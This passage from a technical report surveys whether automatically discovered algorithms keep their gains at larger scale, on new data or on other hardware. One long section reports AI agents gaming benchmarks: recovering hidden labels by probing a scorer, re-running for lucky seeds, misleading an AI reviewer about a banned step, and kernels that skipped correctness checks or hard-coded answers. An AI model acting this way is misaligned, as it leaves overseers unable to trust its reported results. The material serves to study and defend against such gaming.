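| ImageNet photos, ResNet-50 network | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| Language model with 7.5 billion parameters, average over 21 comprehension tasks | 61.3 | 61.7 |

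The baseline is AdamW in the first three rows and Adafactor, a variant that uses less memory, in the last. Large language models trained with Lion and with Adafactor predicted text equally well throughout training. On smaller language datasets, Lion trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less when the dataset is very large and of high quality.

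Lion's advantage also grew with the batch size, the number of examples used for each update. A plausible reason is that taking the sign turns a tiny, noisy gradient into a full-size step, and larger batches give less noisy gradients. The search used batches of only 64 examples, while Lion did best on ImageNet with 4,096, so moving to large training runs happened to favor it in this respect.

PowerSign and AddSign, two optimizers from an earlier automated search, did worse than AdamW in the ImageNet test with altered images. They reached 78.95% and 78.50%, while AdamW reached 80.12%.

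### Lion and its rivals on language models

Later comparisons by other teams are less favorable to Lion on language models. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately and first showed that the usual AdamW baseline was weak. Changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, which is about the speedup many new optimizers had claimed. On models with 130 to 520 million parameters, Lion was at most 5% slower than a well-tuned AdamW and sometimes slightly faster. Its disadvantage grew with model size.

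Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models to make a similar comparison. At 124 million parameters, Lion did poorly with small batches but could match or beat AdamW with large ones. Increasing the model to 210 million parameters hardly changed the ranking of the optimizers, but at 720 million Lion fell behind AdamW even with batches of a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

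Neither team retested Lion on images, so these results don't contradict its gains there. On language models, they match the original finding that Lion's advantage disappears on large datasets, and show that it can become a disadvantage.

The same shrinkage affects optimizers that people designed. The best known is Muon, which treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix and adjusts the whole update together. Wen and colleagues measured its speedup as how many times more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. For Muon and similar optimizers, the speedup fell from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. On a logarithmic scale, 28% of the gain remained. They extrapolated that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, at least with about 20 tokens of training data per parameter.

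That prediction may not hold under other conditions. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon keeps a clear advantage with very large batches, where AdamW becomes unstable. The choice of measure can also matter. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Muon always reached a lower loss in initial training. The researchers then trained the models further on new material and measured both what they learned and what they forgot. The Muon models did better after 2.4 billion tokens of initial training, but the AdamW models did better after larger amounts. A search that scored optimizers by loss in initial training would have chosen Muon even in the cases where AdamW did better after further training.

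### Optimizers that are themselves neural networks

Researchers can train a small neural network to act as the optimizer instead of searching for a formula. For each parameter of the model, this learned optimizer computes an update from the gradient and other statistics. Its tuning problems are the tasks researchers train it on.

VeLO is the largest attempt. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (*VeLO*, 2022) trained this optimizer on a wide variety of networks and reported that it was more than 16 times faster than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on over 14% of their test tasks, even though they had tuned Adam's learning rate for each task. According to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an outside evaluation, the training took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). Users have to tell VeLO in advance how many steps a training run will last.

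Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Celo2* that, despite that huge effort, VeLO failed to generalize to tasks beyond 600 million parameters. They trained their own optimizer, Celo2, for only 4.5 GPU-hours on four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. It still trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than its training tasks, and beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW.

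Such small tasks may be enough because Celo2 learns much less than VeLO does. It learns only the direction of each update, rescales the result to a standard size, and leaves the learning rate to the user. An earlier version, Celo, also learned how the learning rate should change during training, and it failed on large tasks. The right learning rate depends on the size and length of the run, so it is hard to learn from small tasks. Celo2 also borrows a step from Muon and uses AdamW for some parameters, so people designed part of what works at large scale.

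In a follow-up, *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) retrained Celo2 with more emphasis on the later stages of long runs, still on tiny images. The new version beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters but lost to it at 1.3 billion. Size may not be the only reason, because the two smaller models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and the largest on only about eight. Even at 1.3 billion parameters, the retrained version did better than the original Celo2.

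### Network designs

Automated searches for network designs faced the problem of scaling up earlier. In 2018, Barret Zoph and colleagues at Google introduced NASNet. Using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, they searched for a small building block rather than a whole network, and fixed by hand how to stack it. For ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 categories, they stacked more and wider copies of the same block. The resulting network reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 percentage points above the best published design by people. As with Celo2, the search covered only a part that could stay the same at any size, and people handled the scaling.

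Improvements to network designs often fail to carry over between research groups, too. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues retested many published changes to the Transformer, the design behind language models, in one shared setup. Most did not meaningfully help. Many of those that did were minor changes or had been developed in the same codebase Narang's team used. People had proposed most of these changes, so the result shows more about how weak the evidence for new designs is in general than about automated search.

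### A learning rule for games

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, and a learning rule determines how each experience changes its behavior. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning rule that a computer discovered. The first version, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari video games.

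Disco57 scored 13.86 on those games, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the work. On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, and the reported score is the average of the middle half of the results. Disco57 beat the earlier human-designed rules, but the search had used the same 57 games, so the score only measures performance on the problems it was tuned on.

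Disco57 also worked well in environments that the search did not use, which is better evidence of transfer. These were the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. Their goals and controls differ from those of the Atari games, so they are a harder test than new levels of the same games.

A second search used 103 environments, including ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks, and produced a stronger rule, Disco103. The authors attribute such progress to both data and compute, so the wider variety of environments may not explain all of the improvement. Because this search included ProcGen, ProcGen can no longer serve as an unseen benchmark for Disco103.

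### Changes found by AI agents

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent improve the training code of a small language model in a setup he called autoresearch. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12. It trained 11% faster, reaching the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in 1.80 hours instead of 2.02, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026).

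Some of the changes corrected oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the part of the network that relates words to each other. Such corrections have a good chance of helping a model of any size. The increase in size was also modest, and we can't tell from the larger model's 11% gain how much of the small model's gain carried over.

The effects of some agents' changes reverse with a similarly modest increase in model size. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent worked first on CIFAR-10 with a network of 5.8 million parameters, then on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, with one of 22 million. Removing mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the first phase, but restoring it raised accuracy by 0.77 points in the second. The effect of label smoothing, which discourages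 overly confident predictions, reversed in the same way. The agent carried its old settings into the new phase and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. The paper recommends recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings when those conditions change.

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, tested what happens when only the length of training changes. They adapted Karpathy's setup so that agents could pursue nine different goals, such as using less data or training faster. Each candidate trained for up to ten minutes, and it qualified only if it predicted text well enough. Six of the winning programs then trained from scratch for an hour alongside the original program. The measure of quality is bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better:

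| Goal of the search | Search system | Saving at 30 minutes | Bits per byte at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less training time | Sequential Search | 28.5% | 0.9662 |
| Less training time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 0.9647 |
| Fewer tokens | GEAR | 43.3% | 0.9478 |
| Fewer tokens | Sequential Search | 34.4% | 0.9765 |
| Fewer updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | 0.9409 |
| Fewer updates | Sequential Search | 39.6% | 0.9365 |
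| (Original program) | | | 0.9295 |

The saving is how much less time or data, or how many fewer updates, a program had used by 30 minutes than the original needed to reach the same quality. All six programs were still ahead by this measure at three times the length of the search runs, but all of them finished behind the original.

The main cause seems to be the learning rate, which normally falls during training. In one program it reached its minimum after about 27 minutes, and in another it reached zero after about 24, which stopped learning. The same schedules may also have made the programs look better than they were at 30 minutes. Wen and colleagues warn that lowering the learning rate brings a quick improvement, so an optimizer whose rate has already fallen can look better mid-run than one that will finish ahead. If the original program's rate was still high at 30 minutes, the savings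 in the table are too large.

The ideas behind the programs transferred better than the programs themselves. The researchers gave an agent a library of discoveries from the ten-minute searches, which it could select, change and combine to design a program for one-hour training. Its program reached 0.9112 bits per byte, against 0.9295 for the original at the same model size. As with the packing rules, the ideas carried over once they were adapted to the new conditions. The comparison doesn't show how much the library contributed, because the new search could also have found its own improvements for one-hour training.

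### Benchmarks with withheld datasets

Most benchmarks for AI research agents test an algorithm on the same datasets the agent used to develop it. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a system that can generate billions of tasks. In each task, an agent writes part of a learning algorithm, such as its optimizer, and tries it on some datasets. DiscoGen then uses the finished algorithm to train new models on datasets the agent has never seen. DiscoBench is a fixed selection of these tasks.

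Goldie and colleagues tested three openly available language models from 2025 as agents. They compared the results with standard algorithms using Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert wins and losses into points:

| | Datasets used for discovery | Withheld datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 |

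The standard algorithms' lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 grew from 98 Elo points to 146, which lowered DeepSeek's expected share of wins against them from 36% to 30%. Goldie and colleagues see signs of overfitting, but the evidence is weak because GPT-OSS moved the other way and the margins of error for the standard algorithms overlap. The standard algorithms were also ahead on the discovery datasets, so the agents had no average gain to lose. Some failures were basic coding errors. Agents often wrote the dimensions of the discovery data into their code, so it could not run on data of another shape.

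A second experiment gives cleaner evidence about variety than the two Disco rules do. A language model revised an agent's instructions 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The number of revisions was the same in each case, and only the variety changed. The researchers then tested the agents on DiscoBench:

| Tasks used to revise the instructions | Discovery datasets | Withheld datasets | Withheld datasets in new research areas |
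|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

On withheld datasets, more variety always gave a higher rating, although in new research areas the differences were small relative to the margins of error. The discovery datasets showed no such pattern, and a benchmark without withheld data would have ranked the instructions based on five tasks first. Instructions based on few tasks focused on the details of those tasks, while those based on many gave more general advice about research.

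### Moving to another chip

When a search scores algorithms by their running time on one chip, their speed on that chip is a poor guide to their speed on another. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for new ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of the time in training neural networks. Its routines are provably correct, so they give the right answer on any machine, but their speed depends on the chip. The researchers tuned one routine to an Nvidia V100 and another to Google's TPU v2. On large matrices, these were roughly 10 to 20% faster than the usual methods on the same chip. On each chip, the routine tuned for it gave a larger speedup than the routine tuned for the other.

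Hardware can also change which training method is best, even when no search optimizes for speed. Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster than MARS, a refinement of AdamW, while Semenov and colleagues found MARS better. Wen and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to batch size. They had 128 small TPUs, which work efficiently only with batches of at least 400,000 tokens. Semenov and colleagues appear to have worked mostly on one to eight GPUs, and their most thorough tuning used batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens. MARS reduces the noise in gradients, which helps most when batches are small. A laboratory that relied on either ranking while using different hardware could pick the slower optimizer.

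## Higher scores without better algorithms: gaming the benchmark

Some searches return algorithms that game the benchmark, meaning that they raise their scores by methods that do not solve the task the benchmark represents. Tuning a routine to one chip is different, because the routine really does run faster on that chip. Many researchers call gaming the benchmark "reward hacking." NIST, the US standards agency, uses the same term when an AI model in training learns an unintended solution because it earns a high reward.

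Gaming a benchmark doesn't require intent to cheat. The search behind Glucose's false record in 2012 could only change the solver's settings, yet it found some that made the solver give wrong answers.

### Telling gaming from luck and specialization

Let $u(a,x)$ be how well algorithm $a$ does the intended task on problem $x$, and let $U(a)$ be its average over the distribution $D$. The evaluator usually can't measure $u$, so it reports a score $s(a,x)$ instead. An overtuned algorithm has a high average score $\hat S_n(a)$ on the tuning problems but a lower true average $S(a)$ over $D$. A specialized algorithm has a high $S(a)$ and $U(a)$ but does worse on distributions other than $D$. An algorithm that games the benchmark has a high $S(a)$ but a low $U(a)$. Adding more tuning problems doesn't help in this case, because the score accurately measures something other than the intended task.

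Each kind of gain disappears under a different test:

| Source of the gain | Fresh problems | Shifted distribution | Fresh problems, better evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Specialization | Kept | Reduced or lost | Kept |
| Gaming | Usually kept | Often kept | Lost |

A better evaluator checks something that the old one didn't, such as whether Glucose's answers are correct. If nobody can build one, researchers can test the algorithm on a different task, where a shortcut that depends on the first benchmark's rules will probably fail. But an algorithm can also fail there because it is specialized to the first task, so someone still has to read the code to find the cause.

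### Shortcuts in the weak-to-strong study

In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which AI agents gamed a benchmark in several ways. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked teams of Claude agents to train a strong language model using only a weaker model's labels, such as whether a proposed answer to a math problem is correct. The agents outperformed human researchers on this task. It represents a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so a useful method has to get more out of the weak model's labels or the strong model's own knowledge.

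Some of the agents' tricks produced labels without using either model. On the math problems, they found that the most frequent answer was often correct, so they could label answers by counting. On the programming problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models were right more often. This was possible because the researchers had included solutions from several models to stop agents from exploiting one model's style. Agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them to get labels.

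The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' environment and scored the predictions on a separate server. The agents still recovered some labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The agents also trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one. Picking lucky seeds is overtuning by the definitions above, although here the agents did it on purpose.

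Counting answers is a reasonable way to check math if all you need is correct answers. Here it was gaming the benchmark, because it doesn't help us understand how to learn from a weak supervisor.

The math and programming datasets each had a second test set with different or harder problems, but these sets did not reveal which methods exploited patterns in the data, because those methods did well on them too. Presumably the most frequent answer is often right in other math contests as well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

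Limiting the number of submissions didn't suppress the gaming either, unless the limit was extremely tight, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. One reason may be that the earlier bound on luck grows with $\sqrt{\ln K}$ for $K$ candidates, so going from 1,000 submissions to 10 lowers it by only 42%. To exploit the shortcuts in the data, an agent can count answers without submitting anything, then confirm that the trick works with a single submission.

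### Cheating in 1,601 runs

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) used stricter controls. Claude agents searched, with considerable success, for training methods that make language models safer. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. The operating system blocked their access to the held-out data, and an AI monitor had to approve each method's code before it ran. Afterwards, another monitor searched the full record of each run, including the agent's written reasoning, for signs of cheating.

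The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. Some of these runs involved more than one kind:

| Kind of cheating | Runs |
|---|---|
| Re-running an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score | 26 |
| Building training data that copies the benchmark's format | 10 |
| Misleading the AI reviewer about a banned step | 8 |

Only the lucky re-runs ever helped. One of them put an already effective method in the top three on its leaderboard. The study did not report any of the 39 as a best method.

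The 2.4% counts only cheating that the monitor recognized. The monitor's final check used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as most of the agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring.

### A shortcut that passed the held-out test

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov and colleagues had AI agents search for better attack algorithms, which are procedures that compute a fresh harmful input for each target. On one benchmark, an algorithm had to make a language model produce a random piece of text. Its score was a loss that measures how far the model is from doing so, and lower is better. Within eight attempts, an agent based on GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in how runs were started:

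| Method | Loss on tuning problems | Loss on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with the shortcut | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Kimi K2.6, best method | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best method | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, best method without the shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best existing method after conventional tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 |

The shortcut did even better on the held-out problems than on the tuning problems, so an ordinary check for overtuning would have found nothing wrong. Panfilov and colleagues then tried the methods on a different task, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model has to process. On this task, the shortcut method did worse than conventionally tuned existing methods, while GPT-5.5's best method without the shortcut still did better than them. This reversed the order of the agent's two methods on the held-out problems, where the shortcut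 method had scored higher.

The shortcut didn't break the benchmark's rules, but the researchers told the agent to stop using it and left it out of their main comparison because they wanted better algorithms rather than better starting points.

In another case from the same study, held-out problems did reveal gaming. After about 95 attempts at a different task, a Claude agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the evaluation, for example by exceeding a fixed limit and searching over random seeds. The changes greatly reduced its loss on the tuning problem but did not work on held-out problems. Testing on held-out problems is therefore still worthwhile, even though it can't rule out gaming.

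### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a program search that rewrites operations from PyTorch, a machine learning library, as faster kernels (programs that run on Nvidia chips). The announcement drew attention for speedups of 10 to 100 times. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the search on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark and reported a median speedup of 1.34 times, and at least 50 times for some operations.

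Some of the kernels were bogus. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported within days that a Twitter user had examined them and found that the system had cheated the evaluation. Sakana acknowledged that a flaw in the evaluation code had let the system avoid the check for correct results. It apologized in a statement that now precedes Hackster's article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, expected the corrected gains to be closer to 10–100%, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

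Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a common trick that lets a kernel pass such a check without computing anything. The evaluator runs the original operation first and leaves the correct result in the chip's memory. A kernel that does nothing may then receive the same piece of memory for its output, so the evaluator finds the right answer there. Held-out problems don't expose the trick because it works on any fresh input, but clearing the memory between the two runs would.

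Later in 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). Removing the tasks with design flaws reduced the average speedup from 3.13 times to 1.49 times, cutting the gain by about three quarters. These averages aren't directly comparable with the original median, because a few enormous speedups would barely have changed the median.

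One of the removed tasks used a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list contained only one number, so its share was always 1 and the task gave the same result for every input. A kernel with that value written into its code ran 124 times faster than PyTorch.

Another removed task multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch version performed all the multiplications by zero, while the new kernel only scaled each row and ran 51 times faster. The kernel is correct and useful, but a programmer could have gotten most of the speedup by avoiding those multiplications in PyTorch, so this looks more like a weak baseline than gaming.

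The same system also produced some kernels for simple operations that lost speed on input sizes the search had not used, but its kernels for a more complex image-recognition block kept their advantage.

### Whether stronger search makes gaming worse

Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting a loophole that gives a higher score than any score possible without it. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will end with one that uses the loophole if even one candidate exploits it. With $K$ independent candidates, the chance of this is $1-(1-0.001)^K$, which is about 10% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. A more capable agent is more likely to find the loophole on each attempt.

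Measurements from longer searches fit this argument. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of three leading models, measured how often an agent's visible score improved without any improvement on hidden tests. This happened 26.4% of the time after 10 steps and 57.8% of the time after 100.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming projects with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined features. More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and sometimes widened it. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

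Both studies use a broader definition of gaming than the one above. An agent whose features work separately but not together may simply have written unfinished software, and a visible gain can also come from luck or specialization. The 57.8% is therefore probably too high an estimate of gaming alone.

There is also evidence that better AI can reduce the problem. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, more capable models had smaller gaps, though even the best had one. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the first, let one AI agent repeatedly rewrite another's code. They kept the versions that did best on data the rewritten agent couldn't access, which removes much of the reward for inflating the visible score.

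On 38 kernel tests not used in the search, the rate at which gains failed to carry over to real training runs fell from 55% to 32%, although the search did not optimize for this. The drop is about nine tests, and the researchers don't know which changes caused it. One rewrite also fixed a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed.

AI can also look for loopholes so that people can close them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models could game 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%. The researchers then had one AI agent attack each evaluator and another repair it, and checked that legitimate solutions still passed. The success rate of previously reported tricks fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. This is probably because the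 KernelBench tasks share one evaluator, so each repair protects all of them, whereas the Terminal Bench tasks have their own tests. On KernelBench, the repairs also blocked a legitimate way of loading code.

Running times can also be checked against a known physical limit, which few other scores have. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, calculated the fastest each operation could run, given the arithmetic and data movement it needs. They flagged any kernel that beat this limit and had a language model review the code. Without these two checks, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high.

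Instructions to the agent are a weaker safeguard. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a system that tells agents not to cheat but relies on code inspection and isolation to enforce the rule. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, asking agents to criticize their own work reduced gaming by 17 to 19 percentage points in some kernel experiments. It had no consistent effect on a second benchmark and increased gaming in some settings.

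A stronger search will probably game a fixed evaluator more. Whether gaming becomes more common overall depends on how quickly people improve the evaluators. This is easiest when they can check the result directly, as with a kernel's output, and much harder when the benchmark represents a situation that doesn't exist yet. In the weak-to-strong study, the researchers had predicted none of the agents' tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

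## What makes a found algorithm carry over: proofs, varied problems and hard problems

Researchers can find out whether a gain carries over by testing the algorithm on new problems. A mathematical proof can settle this before any testing, but only for the property it covers. Without a proof, researchers try to make gains more likely to carry over by changing the problems used in the search.

### What a proof guarantees

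To multiply the complex numbers $a+bi$ and $c+di$, a computer needs $ac-bd$ and $ad+bc$, which normally takes four multiplications. Three are enough, because

$$ad + bc = (a+b)(c+d) - ac - bd.$$

Expanding the right-hand side proves this for all numbers, which testing on random numbers could not do. The trick therefore saves one multiplication in four on every input. It may not always save time, because it needs five additions and subtractions instead of two. On a chip where those take as long as multiplications, it is slower.

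AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication schemes are longer identities of the same kind. They are correct for every matrix they cover, although their speed depends on the chip. One scheme multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 and gives wrong answers for ordinary numbers.

Some proofs show only how fast an algorithm's number of steps grows with the size of the problem. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a proof that matrix multiplication has an exponent of at most 9/4. This means the number of steps for $n$-by-$n$ matrices needs to grow no faster than roughly $n^{2.25}$, compared with $n^3$ for the school method. The exponent doesn't include the constant that multiplies $n^{2.25}$, which could be large. If a method took a billion times $n^{2.25}$ steps,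 it would beat $n^3$ only for matrices with more than a trillion rows.

A similar guarantee exists for linear programming, a problem that companies solve every day. The task is to choose $d$ quantities that minimize a cost, which is a weighted sum of them, while keeping $n$ other weighted sums within limits. An example is finding the cheapest mix of animal feeds that supplies enough of each nutrient. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-found algorithm that solves such problems in strongly polynomial time. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Huiberts describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in her field.

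The ellipsoid method had already given a weaker guarantee. Its running time is at most a polynomial in $n$, $d$ and $L$, where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write down the problem's numbers. Recording the feed prices to more decimal places can therefore increase both the number of arithmetic steps and the work in each step. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a limit on the number of steps that depends only on $n$ and $d$.

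This limit holds for every linear program, so nobody needs to check it on held-out problems. But it doesn't predict the running time on any particular problem. An algorithm that took up to $d^{10}$ steps would be strongly polynomial, but for 1,000 quantities it could need $10^{30}$ steps, which is too many to be practical.

The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, shows that a theorem can have little bearing on practice. The possible solutions form a many-sided shape, and the textbook version of the method moves along its edges from corner to corner. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release also disproved the conjecture that a reasonably short path always exists. The textbook version therefore can't be fast on every problem. Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited, because the smallest counterexample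 apparently has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions and real simplex programs don't follow the textbook. For example, they slightly alter the problem's limits, and she and her coauthors had already proved that a version that does this runs in polynomial time.

A search can also lose a guarantee that its starting algorithm had. Best Fit never uses more than about 1.7 times the minimum number of bins, whatever the items. FS1, which FunSearch evolved from Best Fit, can use twice the minimum, for example when every item has size 70. The search scored algorithms only by their average result on its tuning problems, so the score did not reward keeping the guarantee.

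### One program for every size

A search can aim for a general solution from the start. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's standard mode looked for the best object of one fixed size, such as the best packing of 11 shapes. In its "generalizer mode", a program had to produce a solution for any size $n$ and was scored on its results over a range of sizes.

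One of these problems concerns Kakeya sets. Take a cube-shaped grid with $p$ points along each side, where $p$ is a prime number and lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve scored each program by the average size of its sets, relative to the grid, for many large primes. One program led to sets with at most

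$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For $p = 13$, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid.

The search could show only that the program worked for the primes it had tried. Another Google system, Deep Think, then derived a formula for the size of the sets and a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, put the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The result holds for infinitely many primes, but not for 7 or 11, which leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The gain over the best earlier bound was small because the new bound has the same first two terms.

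General programs of this kind were the exception. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found formulas valid for all sizes "in some instances", and that the full route from discovery to a machine-checked proof rarely worked. For Kakeya sets in four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

Scoring on a range of sizes can still reward tricks that don't carry over to larger sizes. On the related problem of Nikodym sets, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve hints from a published paper. It reproduced the paper's construction and slightly improved on it with small heuristics that happened to work well for small primes. There is no evidence that this improvement would continue for larger primes.

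The researchers also noticed that programs generalized better when AlphaEvolve was shown earlier solutions only for small $n$, and that searching on a whole family of related problems improved the results. These lessons are compatible, because restricting the earlier solutions limits what the language model can copy, and using a family of problems widens the range on which its programs have to work. The first lesson also fits the finding by Bertran and colleagues that strategies which still work after being compressed into a short summary rarely overfit. Both lessons come from experience with many runs, not from a controlled comparison.

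### Sets of complementary heuristics

When problems differ a lot, one rule may not suit all of them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EoH-S*, therefore evolve a small set of heuristics and judge the set as a whole. If $f_i(h)$ is the waste of heuristic $h$ on problem $i$, the score of a set $H$ on $m$ problems is

$$F(H) = \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \min_{h \in H} f_i(h).$$

A set of heuristics is scored by taking the lowest waste any of them achieves on each problem, then averaging across the problems. Suppose heuristic A wastes 2%, 2% and 8% on three problems, B wastes 3%, 3% and 7%, and C wastes 9%, 9% and 1%. A and B have the best individual averages, but together they score 3.7%. A and C together score 1.7%, because C does well on the one problem where A does badly.

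The search repeats three steps:

1. It asks a language model for new heuristics. Some requests include the two existing heuristics whose results differ most across the problems, and ask for something different from both. Others ask for a refinement of one good heuristic.
2. It pools the old and new heuristics and keeps the one with the best average.
3. It then adds whichever heuristic lowers $F(H)$ most, and repeats this until the set is full.

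The tuning set had 128 bin-packing problems with Weibull item sizes, bins of 100 and between 200 and 2,000 items. The test problems had larger bins and up to 10,000 items. This table shows the waste on one group of tuning problems and two groups of test problems:

| | 1,000–2,000 items, bins of 100 (tuning) | 5,000 items, bins of 200 | 10,000 items, bins of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 3.72% | 1.61% | 0.50% |
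| EoH, published rule | 7.50% | 0.44% | 0.42% |
| EoH, evolved on the 128 problems | 3.71% | 1.82% | 0.59% |
| The same, using its ten best rules | 3.68% | 1.58% | 0.51% |
| EoH-S | 3.14% | 0.33% | 0.10% |

The published EoH rule, found by searching on problems with 5,000 items, did well on the large problems but wasted twice as much as Best Fit on the smaller ones. (*Evolution of Heuristics* reported much better results for this rule at 1,000 items, so the size of the failure is uncertain.) Running EoH again on the 128 problems removed this failure but also almost all of the gain. With 5,000 items, the new rule was worse than Best Fit, while the old one wasted about a quarter as much. So for a single rule, searching on more varied problem sizes made the result safer but much worse near the size used in the original search.

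EoH-S avoided this trade-off by dividing the work among several rules. More rules alone aren't enough, since EoH's ten best did little better than its single best. All ten were selected for their average performance and were presumably good at the same things.

In online packing, however, nobody can try every rule in the set and keep the best result, as the scoring does. A delivery company can plan its routes with every heuristic in a set and use the shortest, but a packer who has to place each item on arrival would need to know beforehand which rule suits the coming items. The algorithm selectors for numerical optimization rarely managed such predictions on unfamiliar problems. EoH's ten best rules were scored the same way, so EoH-S's lead over them is meaningful, but its lead over Best Fit, a single rule, is partly an artifact of the scoring.

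The researchers also chose the new problems themselves, and all of them still used item sizes from a Weibull distribution. Best Fit wasted much less space with larger bins, which suggests that the bins grew while the items stayed the same size, a real but limited change. One of the six test groups, with 1,000 items and bins of capacity 500, was too easy to be informative. Almost every method that Liu and colleagues evolved on the 128 problems wasted about 1.24% there, which is what one extra bin in 81 would give.

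### Hard problems near the tuning set

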